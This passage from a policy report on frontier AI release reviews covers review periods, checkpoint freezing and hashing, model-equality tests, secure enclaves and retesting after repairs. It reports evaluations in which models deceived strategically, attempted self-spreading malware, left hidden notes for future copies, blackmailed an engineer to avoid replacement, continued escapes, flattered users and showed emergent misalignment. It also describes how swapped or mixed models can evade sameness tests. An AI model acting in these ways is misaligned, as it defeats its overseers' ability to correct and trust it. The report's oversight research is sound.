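However, a five-week wait delays more progress as development speeds up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that pace, a five-week wait delays about as much progress as a ten-week wait would have then. A rival with no such rule could take customers during the wait, and this is the hardest part of the objection for a company acting alone to answer. The company can limit the damage with early checkpoints and the shorter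 tier for updates, but only a rule that also binds its rivals would remove the disadvantage.

The review period also delays benefits to the public, since a better model might help doctors or programmers. The old model remains available, so for most uses the loss is five weeks of the new model's improvement over it. That improvement could be large for a few users, and a company could give them early access under supervision.

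Security fixes need separate treatment because delay can leave people exposed to a known danger. Many urgent fixes, such as a new filter or a changed system prompt, don't change the weights, so the company can apply them to the existing product immediately. If a fix needs new weights, the repaired model should usually qualify for the five-day tier. If the fix can't wait that long, the company can grant an exception, as banks do, with an end date and a limit on use. It should not bundle the fix with a much more capable model and claim that both are urgent.

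### Too few evaluators

Outside evaluators are already overstretched. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request. If each review takes four times as long, the same people can do a quarter as many.

As a rough estimate, suppose five companies each release four major models a year, and each model needs a separate review for each of the four risks that the EU code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. If each review takes a team of four people 20 days, a team working 240 days a year can do 12 reviews. The industry would need 80 reviews a year, which requires seven teams, or 28 people. Ten or twelve teams would be more realistic, because releases come in bunches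 and a queue grows quickly when no team has spare time. Companies that spend billions on each generation of models could afford this.

Money may be less of an obstacle than expertise, though. METR reported in August on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but experts who can test for both biological danger and software faults are harder to find than donors. New organisations also need the means to run tests themselves. Adan and colleagues examined the three published joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's contributed tasks, translations and analysis but had no documented runs of its own. A company that wants more qualified evaluators will have to supply computing and model access to teams that don't yet have them.

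Where outside evaluators are still in short supply, the EU code lets a company go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. This is a separate use of the 20-day figure and gives no one any testing time. The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. It would be sensible to also give internal reviewers the days that outside evaluators would have had, on top of their own.

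### Whether automated testing makes fixed days obsolete

Software can now run thousands of tests in a day, and AI agents can write new tests and read the results. A minimum review period stated in days might soon seem odd, because the work could take much less time.

In the worked schedule, however, the full runs take three of the 20 days, so even instant runs would leave 17 days of work. AI can shorten some of that work too, but its output needs checking. The international network's guidance warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score, and recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. During the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues.

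Better models also create more work for testers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills a model would need to speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. This year's model may get a perfect score within an hour on an automated test suite built for last year's, and the company would then learn only that it needs a harder test.

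The objection is a good reason not to treat the 20-day floor as permanent, and a company should reconsider it every year. If reviewers regularly find nothing serious after day 8, a shorter floor would be justified.

### Periodic assessment in place of release reviews

The most serious alternative is to review the whole company at regular intervals instead of tying reviews to releases. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one hard to shut down. That conclusion depends on each company's monitoring and security,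 so a review of a single model could not have supported it. In its June *Progress Report* (2026), METR called periodic assessment "much more promising" for misalignment risks than reviews of one model at its public release.

A periodic assessment is not tied to a launch date, and it covers models that a company never sells. But with an assessment every three months, a model released at a random time waits six or seven weeks on average for the next one. Publication adds to the delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time the public learned this, 16 weeks had passed and Anthropic had released newer models.

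Companies also keep much control over such assessments. In the trial, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

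METR has used both methods. Its past work, listed in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes company-wide exercises in February to March and August to October 2026, as well as evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to work inside companies continuously, but still consider it important to test the final checkpoint before release. The two methods suit different dangers. The risk that a model escapes its developer's control begins on its first day of internal use, while the risk that it helps someone make a weapon becomes much larger once people outside the company can use it.

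Periodic work can also make release reviews shorter. Evaluators who already have company laptops, signed agreements and knowledge of the internal systems don't need to spend the first week of each review getting them. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to hosting a permanent outside team on those terms. For such a team, most of the conditions for starting the clock would hold before the release candidate existed, so day 1 could be the day the company froze the checkpoint.

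## How to freeze a checkpoint and show that it is the one released

If the review period starts when a company freezes a checkpoint, the company must be able to identify exactly what it froze and later show that customers got the same thing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in safety tests, so a developer could gain by giving evaluators one version and customers another.

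### What to freeze and what to record

Two copies of a model with the same training can differ. Companies often round the weights to fewer digits, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) tested this on Meta's Llama 3 models. Rounding to 8 bits lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of maths problems from about 20% to 15%, but didn't change the 70-billion-parameter model's score. A reviewer can't know in advance whether rounding will affect a model's performance, so the company should freeze the precision along with the weights.

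| Item | How a change could undermine test results | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training can alter any skill or behaviour | Freeze |
| Numerical precision | Rounding can weaken some skills | Freeze, or have reviewers test each precision on sale |
| System prompt | New instructions can make the model more or less willing to help with harmful requests | Freeze, apart from details such as today's date |
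| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes unlikely answers more common | Freeze the defaults and the range customers may choose |
| Filters | A looser filter lets more harmful answers through | Record every version |
| Tools | A model that can run code or search the web can do more | Freeze the list of tools and permissions; record their versions |
| Serving software | A fault can corrupt answers from a sound model | Record every version and retest |

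The company can freeze the first four strictly because it controls them completely and seldom needs to change them in a hurry. But if someone finds a way round a filter, the company should block it that day, even in the middle of a review. Serving software also needs frequent repairs, and a large developer may run several versions at once on different kinds of chip. A dated record of changes to the filters and serving software lets reviewers decide which tests to repeat.

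Microsoft publishes a similar list for one of its AI services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

### Tying a less restricted version to the release candidate

Reviewers also need a version with fewer safeguards, partly to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators with both versions can measure how well the safeguards work. If the version with fewer safeguards answers 90 of 100 dangerous questions and the other version answers two, the additional safeguards blocked 88 answers.

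When the safeguards are filters or a system prompt, the company can switch them off for reviewers. The weights stay the same, so the link to the release candidate is easy to prove. A helpful-only model is harder to link because its different training gave it different weights. The company should make it from the release candidate or a close ancestor, and record which checkpoint it started from and what training it added.

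Researchers have designed ways to prove that one model was derived from another. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *Attestable Audits*, in which a sealed computer takes in the original model, produces a compressed version and publishes a signed statement linking the two. They suggest that the same step could cover further training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the weights throughout training, so that a verifier can later match any checkpoint to the recorded run.

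Even if the helpful-only version is proven to be connected to the release candidate, the two may not be equally capable. Reviewers should therefore give both the same harmless tests, such as ordinary programming and biology questions. If the helpful-only version does worse on these, its results on dangerous tasks may understate what the release candidate could do.

### Hashing, signing and registering

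A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Similarly, if an engineer alters one weight out of a trillion, the hash changes completely. Outsiders can't use the hash to reconstruct the weights.

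A company signs the hash to vouch for it. It keeps one number, the private key, secret and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common signing method, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3, and signing and checking both also use the number 33. To sign a hash of 4, the company raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the power of 3, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone had replaced the hash with 5, the check would have failed. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

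With these tools, a company can freeze a checkpoint in four steps:

1. It hashes the weights and every other item in the table, and signs the dated list. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a computer can hash in about half an hour at a gigabyte a second.
2. It sends the signed list to a register kept by someone else, in which nobody can alter old entries.
3. It gives reviewers an endpoint (an address to which their software sends prompts) pinned to that entry, so that it never switches to a newer version. Reviewers put the entry's number in their report.
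4. On release day it hashes the files on its public servers and signs the result. The keeper of the register compares the two lists and publishes whether they match.

The register can be simple. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes a design in which a model's publisher submits the weights to a trusted registrar, who fixes a fingerprint of them and publishes an identifier before anyone uses the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the number in a reviewer's report can be arbitrary, so it need not reveal trade secrets.

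Short items such as system prompts need extra protection because a rival could guess likely versions, hash them and look for a match. To prevent this, the company can add a long random number to the prompt before hashing it. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines it by two properties: outsiders learn nothing about the contents, and the company cannot later claim that it committed to something else.

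Step 4 is the weak point because only the company sees the files on its servers. A dishonest company could sign the old hash while running a different model. That would be a false written statement, which an inspector with server access could expose but a customer could not.

### Identical weights that behave differently

Even if the company reports the hash honestly and it matches, there can still be faults in how the company runs the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains three such faults, which affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and tries to keep the models' quality equivalent on all of them.

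On 5 August, Anthropic's routing system began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August raised the share to as much as 16%. On 25 August, a bad configuration on the Google chips made the model occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers.

The third fault was in the software that picks the next word. Part of the system calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers and part with 32-bit numbers, so the two parts sometimes ranked different words as most likely, and the most likely word could be dropped. In late August, engineers removed an earlier workaround, which exposed a deeper error that it had hidden. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

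The second and third faults arose while the system was generating text, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations also missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Reviewers could easily have missed it too. The routing system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so one tester might have received several poor responses while another saw nothing unusual.

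Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. A company with a frozen checkpoint should do the same on every kind of chip, starting on release day, and compare the answers with those from the reviewers' endpoint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous automated monitoring for this kind of drift, and having audit findings lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true.

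### How an outsider can test for sameness

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can still compare its answers with a set known to come from the right version. A single answer is weak evidence, since a model usually words its replies differently each time. But hundreds of answers show patterns, and these differ slightly if the model has been changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The tester collects one set of answers from the reference model and another from the service under suspicion, using the same prompts. To compare two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates:

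difference = average match within set A + average match within set B − 2 × average match between A and B

Suppose set A contains "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and set B contains "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two answers in each set match in two positions. Across the sets, two of the four pairs match in one position and the other two match in none, so the average is 0.5. The difference is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, the difference would average zero over many repetitions.

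The tester can check whether a difference could be due to chance by pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two new sets and recalculating the difference, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a difference as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the two models are not the same.

Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers from each model, ten to each of 25 prompts. The test had a median success rate of 77.4% against models that had been watermarked or rounded to fewer bits, but it did much worse at telling 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It also detected light further training more than half the time, after as few as 42 steps, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia. This matters for a frozen checkpoint because a company might be tempted to train it a little more.

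They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, since an unusual setting or a software fault can also cause one.

Reviewers who don't have a closed model's weights can make their own reference set. In the last days of a review, they could collect a few hundred answers from the pinned endpoint, with all the settings that customers will get, and keep the prompts secret. After the launch, they would send the same prompts from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. Secrecy matters because a company that recognised the prompts could send them to the frozen version and everyone else's prompts to a different one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which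 cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

Mixing two versions also makes a switch harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers with those from a rounded model, the equality test flagged the mixture no more often than chance. They also found that the same model can look quite different on two honest services. Even with randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies across 100 prompts.

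Newer tests handle both problems better. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. On 26 honest services, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped in another model for 10% of requests, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. But its reference models were all publicly downloadable, and a company's next checkpoint may resemble the last one more closely than those substitutes resembled the originals. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that a dishonest provider could also train a weaker model to imitate the characteristic habits of a stronger one.

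Testers can learn more from each answer if the service also reveals the probability of each token. Few services reveal these probabilities in full. In March 2025, OpenAI gave them for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic gave none, according to Cai and colleagues. To make checking easier, a company could give reviewers these probabilities before release and again afterwards.

### Attestation and secure enclaves

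Special hardware can greatly reduce the need to trust the company's statement about its servers. A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory even the operator cannot read or alter. When the enclave starts up, the chip hashes the software inside it and signs the hash, a process called attestation. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each of its latest data-centre chips during manufacture and never exposes the key to software. If the enclave also hashes the model's weights, anyone who trusts the chip maker can check which model is running without seeing the weights.

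Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves to connect an audit to a product. One enclave runs the auditor's tests and publishes the result with the hashes of the model and the tests. Later, another enclave serves customers, but only if its model has the same hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audit, though customers can't judge from the signature whether the tests were any good.

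Their prototype ran a small model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Graphics chips with built-in enclaves have since removed most of that cost. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1–3% on a machine with up to eight chips, though poor settings raised it to 30–40%. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. In tests of another system, *EnclaveX* (2026), attestation took about 1.2 seconds.

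In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind took part in the first double-blind test of a company's own confidential model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini Flash-Lite model, and Google could not see their questions. Each side put its material into the enclave, and the test ran only after both had approved the code. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute used only public stand-ins, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

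MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes gaps in the 2026 pilot. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so outsiders still had to trust Google to some extent. The setup reduced speed by under 5%, and most of the expense went on legal agreements and reviewing code. The pilot was also designed to keep secrets. To prove that the public gets the tested model, Google would also have to serve customers from enclaves and let outsiders compare the hashes.

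Flash-Lite was small enough to run on a single chip, but frontier models may not be. NVIDIA's enclaves can join up to eight chips. Eight of the chips that Asad and Grunseid tested have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight but not at two. Many frontier models probably need several linked machines, and the team behind the Google pilot has named supporting them as its next goal.

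Enclaves are therefore close to practical for testing, but further off for serving millions of customers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring them into everyday use, but still finds a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. Someone also has to check the enclave system itself. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review one that Google had built. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that newer enclaves are faster partly because they give up resistance to physical attack, which is a serious weakness when the company being checked owns the building that houses them.

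For now, a company can use signed hashes and a register for every release, invite outsiders to run equality tests, and add enclaves as they become available. The hashes, register and equality tests need no new hardware and could start with the next model.

### Whether longer access makes theft more likely

A company might object that each extra person with access to an unreleased model, and each extra day of access, increases the risk of theft. Giving four outside teams access for twenty days creates much more exposure than giving one team access for three. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen logins, accidental leaks and access that continues after it should have ended.

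The procedure described here avoids the worst of these because reviewers send prompts to an endpoint and never hold the weights. A thief with a reviewer's login could still use the model, or collect enough answers to help train an imitation. The helpful-only version is the most dangerous to lose because it would not refuse to help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risk with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts that shut off automatically, staff screening and secure rooms on the company's premises.

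Each team should also get only the access it needs. Biologists can work with the biology filters off and the hacking filters on, while a cybersecurity team gets the reverse. The company can limit the helpful-only version to a few named people, and require them to use it on site if the model is especially dangerous.

Some security measures hinder the review. A tight limit on the number of prompts would make copying harder but also hamper the search for rare behaviour, so it is better to investigate any use well above the agreed rate. Full logs would help to catch a thief, but they would also show the company the reviewers' secret test questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see both sides' material. The intermediary could hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of misuse.

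Evaluators don't need continued access after the review, but the company should keep the frozen checkpoint in secure storage. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to return to the same version after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat their tests. If someone disputes a result a year later, the company can reopen the endpoint for a few days, and the registered hash will show whether this is the same checkpoint.

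## What to do when the model changes after the freeze

When reviewers find a problem, engineers usually fix it by changing the model, which produces a model the reviewers have never tested. Restarting a 20-day review after every fix would give companies a strong reason to leave problems unfixed, but releasing the fixed model without further testing would mean that freezing the checkpoint had achieved little. How much retesting a fix needs depends on how far a small change can alter the rest of the model.

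### How much a small change can do

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that further training can make a model less safe. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model on their own examples, and tested the model on 330 harmful requests before and after. GPT-3.5 Turbo initially gave answers with the worst possible harmfulness score to 1.8% of the requests. Training it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised this to 88.8%. Even training on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data lowered the rate only to 22.1%.

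These figures are mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but researchers have since found stranger effects in larger models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and talked of killing people or taking over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known rate of such answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

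Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 neutral sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o also became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs. Both were large, with more than 200 billion parameters, which is a reason not to dismiss the effect in frontier models.

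The misalignment also appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no significant misalignment, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. A check at step 8 alone would have missed the change. Training on bad financial advice can have the same effect as training on bad code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

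A repair can also look better than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on good advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 examples, and further training on bad advice did not make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparent recovery largely disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. A standard test of harmful requests also showed no strong sign of the misalignment, which appeared mainly in answers to harmless questions. A company that reran only its harmful requests after a repair could therefore miss this kind of misalignment.

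These experiments show what a small amount of training can do to a model. They don't establish how often an ordinary repair goes wrong, because no company would knowingly use insecure code or reckless financial advice to repair a model.

### Changes that alter little

Many changes do very little harm. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update of a model from May. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the two on requests that break Anthropic's rules. The new version responded harmlessly to 98.76% of them and the old one to 97.27%, with margins of error of less than half a point. Needless refusals stayed below 0.1% for both. In 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, the update cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often. It did slightly worse on some tests of whether a model cheats on programming tasks. Anthropic made this assessment itself, and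 it had designed the update to behave much like the original.

The addendum also shows why a company should test both versions at the same time. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 scored 98.43% on the earlier form of this test. By August, it had refreshed some questions, added new topics and limited the test to English, and the same model scored 97.27%. Someone who compared the new version's August score with the old version's May score would have seen an improvement of 0.3 points instead of 1.5.

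Ordinary extra training can even make a model safer. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), whether it appears to help or harm depends partly on the safety test and how researchers grade the answers. Chance also affects the results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another 82%.

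A company that retrains a model in the same way cannot assume it will get the same model. Reviewers need to test the actual weights. The company should also tell them how many versions it trained, because if it trained ten and submitted the one with the best safety score, part of that score would be due to luck.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release its best-known failed update, a version of GPT-4o that passed its tests but was too eager to please. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

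The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, the tendency to be too eager to please, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than a few testers' vague unease and released the update.

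The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision, concluded that no launch is "small", and promised to let testers' impressions block a release even when the measurements look good.

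A frozen checkpoint would not by itself have prevented the sycophancy, since OpenAI appears to have released the model it tested. Rerunning the existing tests would not have prevented it either, because none of them measured sycophancy. A few more days might have helped if the uneasy testers had used them to work out what was bothering them. Testing the combined update was essential because the sycophancy came from how the changes worked together.

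### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The snapshot deceived people strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some test runs it tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

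Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and attributed most of it to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful system prompts. In its tests, Apollo often told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and early versions followed such instructions far too readily. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only set of fine-tuning examples that contained harmful system prompts. It restored them, but it did not think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to the training.

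Anthropic released the repaired model in May 2025 with Apollo's warning in the system card. The company had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version, but its own automated tests of similar situations led it to believe that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final version, but thought companies that disclosed no such risks were far worse.

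This review was successful in many ways. Outsiders reported a serious problem early, the company made large changes, and the public could read about it. But the people who had found the problem did not check the solution. Apollo already had working tests and a baseline, so a second round would have taken much less work than the first.

Anthropic's own results also gave reason to review the model again. In one artificial scenario, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. The model also tended to continue an escape from the company's servers once it believed one had started. This fault largely remained because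 Anthropic had added training against it only very late.

### A procedure for changes

If a company and its reviewers agree on a procedure before the freeze, they can avoid arguing about each repair under pressure. The first step is to classify the change. The table gives one possible scheme, based on the 20-day review and the five-day tier for small updates.

| Type of change | Example | Retesting | Effect on the review period |
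|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction outside the weights | A filter blocks one more kind of request | Test the filter, including on harmless requests | None |
| Targeted repair to the weights | Further training to stop one kind of harmful answer | Run the fixed set of tests on both versions | At least five business days must remain |
| Expansion or broad change | A new tool, a new skill or extensive retraining | Full review | Restart |

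An update that combines several types of change should be classified as the most serious of them. If it is unclear which of two types applies, the more serious one should be used. As with review tiers, the head of internal review should classify the change, and outside reviewers should be able to move it to a more serious type. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access, in which evaluators can only send prompts and get little information about the model, may be enough for a minor update. That would let outside reviewers take part in a retest without lengthy new arrangements.

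The second step is to run a fixed set of tests, chosen before the freeze, on the frozen and changed versions under the same conditions. The tests should cover harmless and harmful questions, flattery, deception, and dangerous skills. The reviewers who found the original problem should also try to reproduce it with prompts the engineers have not seen, because the engineers may have taught the model to refuse one wording while it still answers another.

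The third step is to compare the results with a margin, the largest worsening both sides have agreed to tolerate. If the new version is clearly within the margin on every test, the company accepts it and the original end date stands, provided five business days remain. If a result is unclear, or a reviewer has a specific worry that no test measures, the period is extended by up to ten business days. If the new version is clearly worse than the margin allows, the company must repair it again, return to the frozen version or restart the review.

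Reviewers should be able to ask for an extension because a model "feels off", as GPT-4o did. They should use the extra days to turn the feeling into something they can test, since a company can't reasonably delay a launch forever over an impression.

### A worked example

Suppose on day 12 of a 20-day review, an outside team finds that a model will help users steal passwords if they present the request as fiction. Engineers train the model further and hand over a new version on the morning of day 14. The fixed set has 40 tests of 1,000 prompts each, and the agreed margin for most tests is two percentage points.

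If the frozen version gives bad answers at rate a and the new version at rate b, with n prompts for each, the plausible range for the true increase is about:

(b − a) ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n)

This is a standard 95% range. The table shows three of the 40 results.

| Test | Frozen version | New version | Increase, in points | Plausible range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with hacking | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0.1 | −1.4 to 1.6 | Within the margin |
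| Gives harmful answers to harmless questions | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.4 | 0.3 to 2.5 | Unclear |
| Agrees with users' false claims | 8.0% | 14.0% | 6.0 | 3.3 to 8.7 | Outside the margin |

For the unclear test, the reviewers run 4,000 fresh prompts on each version. The rates are now 1.1% and 1.5%. The plausible range for the increase is −0.1 to 0.9 points, which is within the margin, so the first result was mostly due to chance.

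The third result suggests that the password repair has made the model more inclined to agree with whatever users tell it. The engineers adjust their training examples and deliver another version on day 17, which passes all 40 tests by the end of day 18. The reviewers then get five business days with it, so the review ends on day 23 instead of day 20. The company loses three days instead of the 16 or so it would have lost if the second repair had restarted the whole period.

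The margin matters because it reduces false alarms. Suppose the company had flagged every test on which the new version did significantly worse than the old one, using the usual 5% threshold. Even if the two versions behaved identically, each test would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 40 independent tests, the company should expect two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Managers would soon learn to dismiss alarms, including real ones.

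Statisticians often deal with this by demanding stronger evidence from each test. With 40 tests, the threshold would fall from 5% to 0.125%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But a stricter threshold makes real damage easier to miss. Using a margin and running more prompts works better here. If both versions give bad answers 3% of the time, about a quarter of tests with 1,000 prompts will give an unclear result. With 4,000 prompts, fewer than one in a thousand will. Short prompts take little compute, so the company can get much of this certainty by running more of them instead of adding days to the review.

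A margin of two points would be far too loose for the worst behaviour. If the frozen version gave useful help with a biological weapon in 0.1% of attempts, that margin would permit a rate about 20 times as high. A margin of 0.1 points would be safer, but the reviewers would need about 21,000 prompts per version to give an unchanged model a 90% chance of passing. They can't run that many when a task takes a model ten hours. For slow tests, they have to repeat a few runs, read the results closely and use the extension if they remain unsure.

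### How other rules treat changes

The lower tier in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also relies on comparison, and covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment that judged its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. It must also allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors in the comparison. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

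The company makes the comparison itself, though it must justify its reasoning to the European AI Office. The code sets no numerical margin, so reviewers who wanted a firm limit would have to negotiate one.

Banks have less freedom over large changes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), a bank needs its supervisor's approval for a material change to a model it uses to calculate its capital requirements for credit risk, but only has to notify the supervisor of a lesser change. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025) describes the same division for market risk models.

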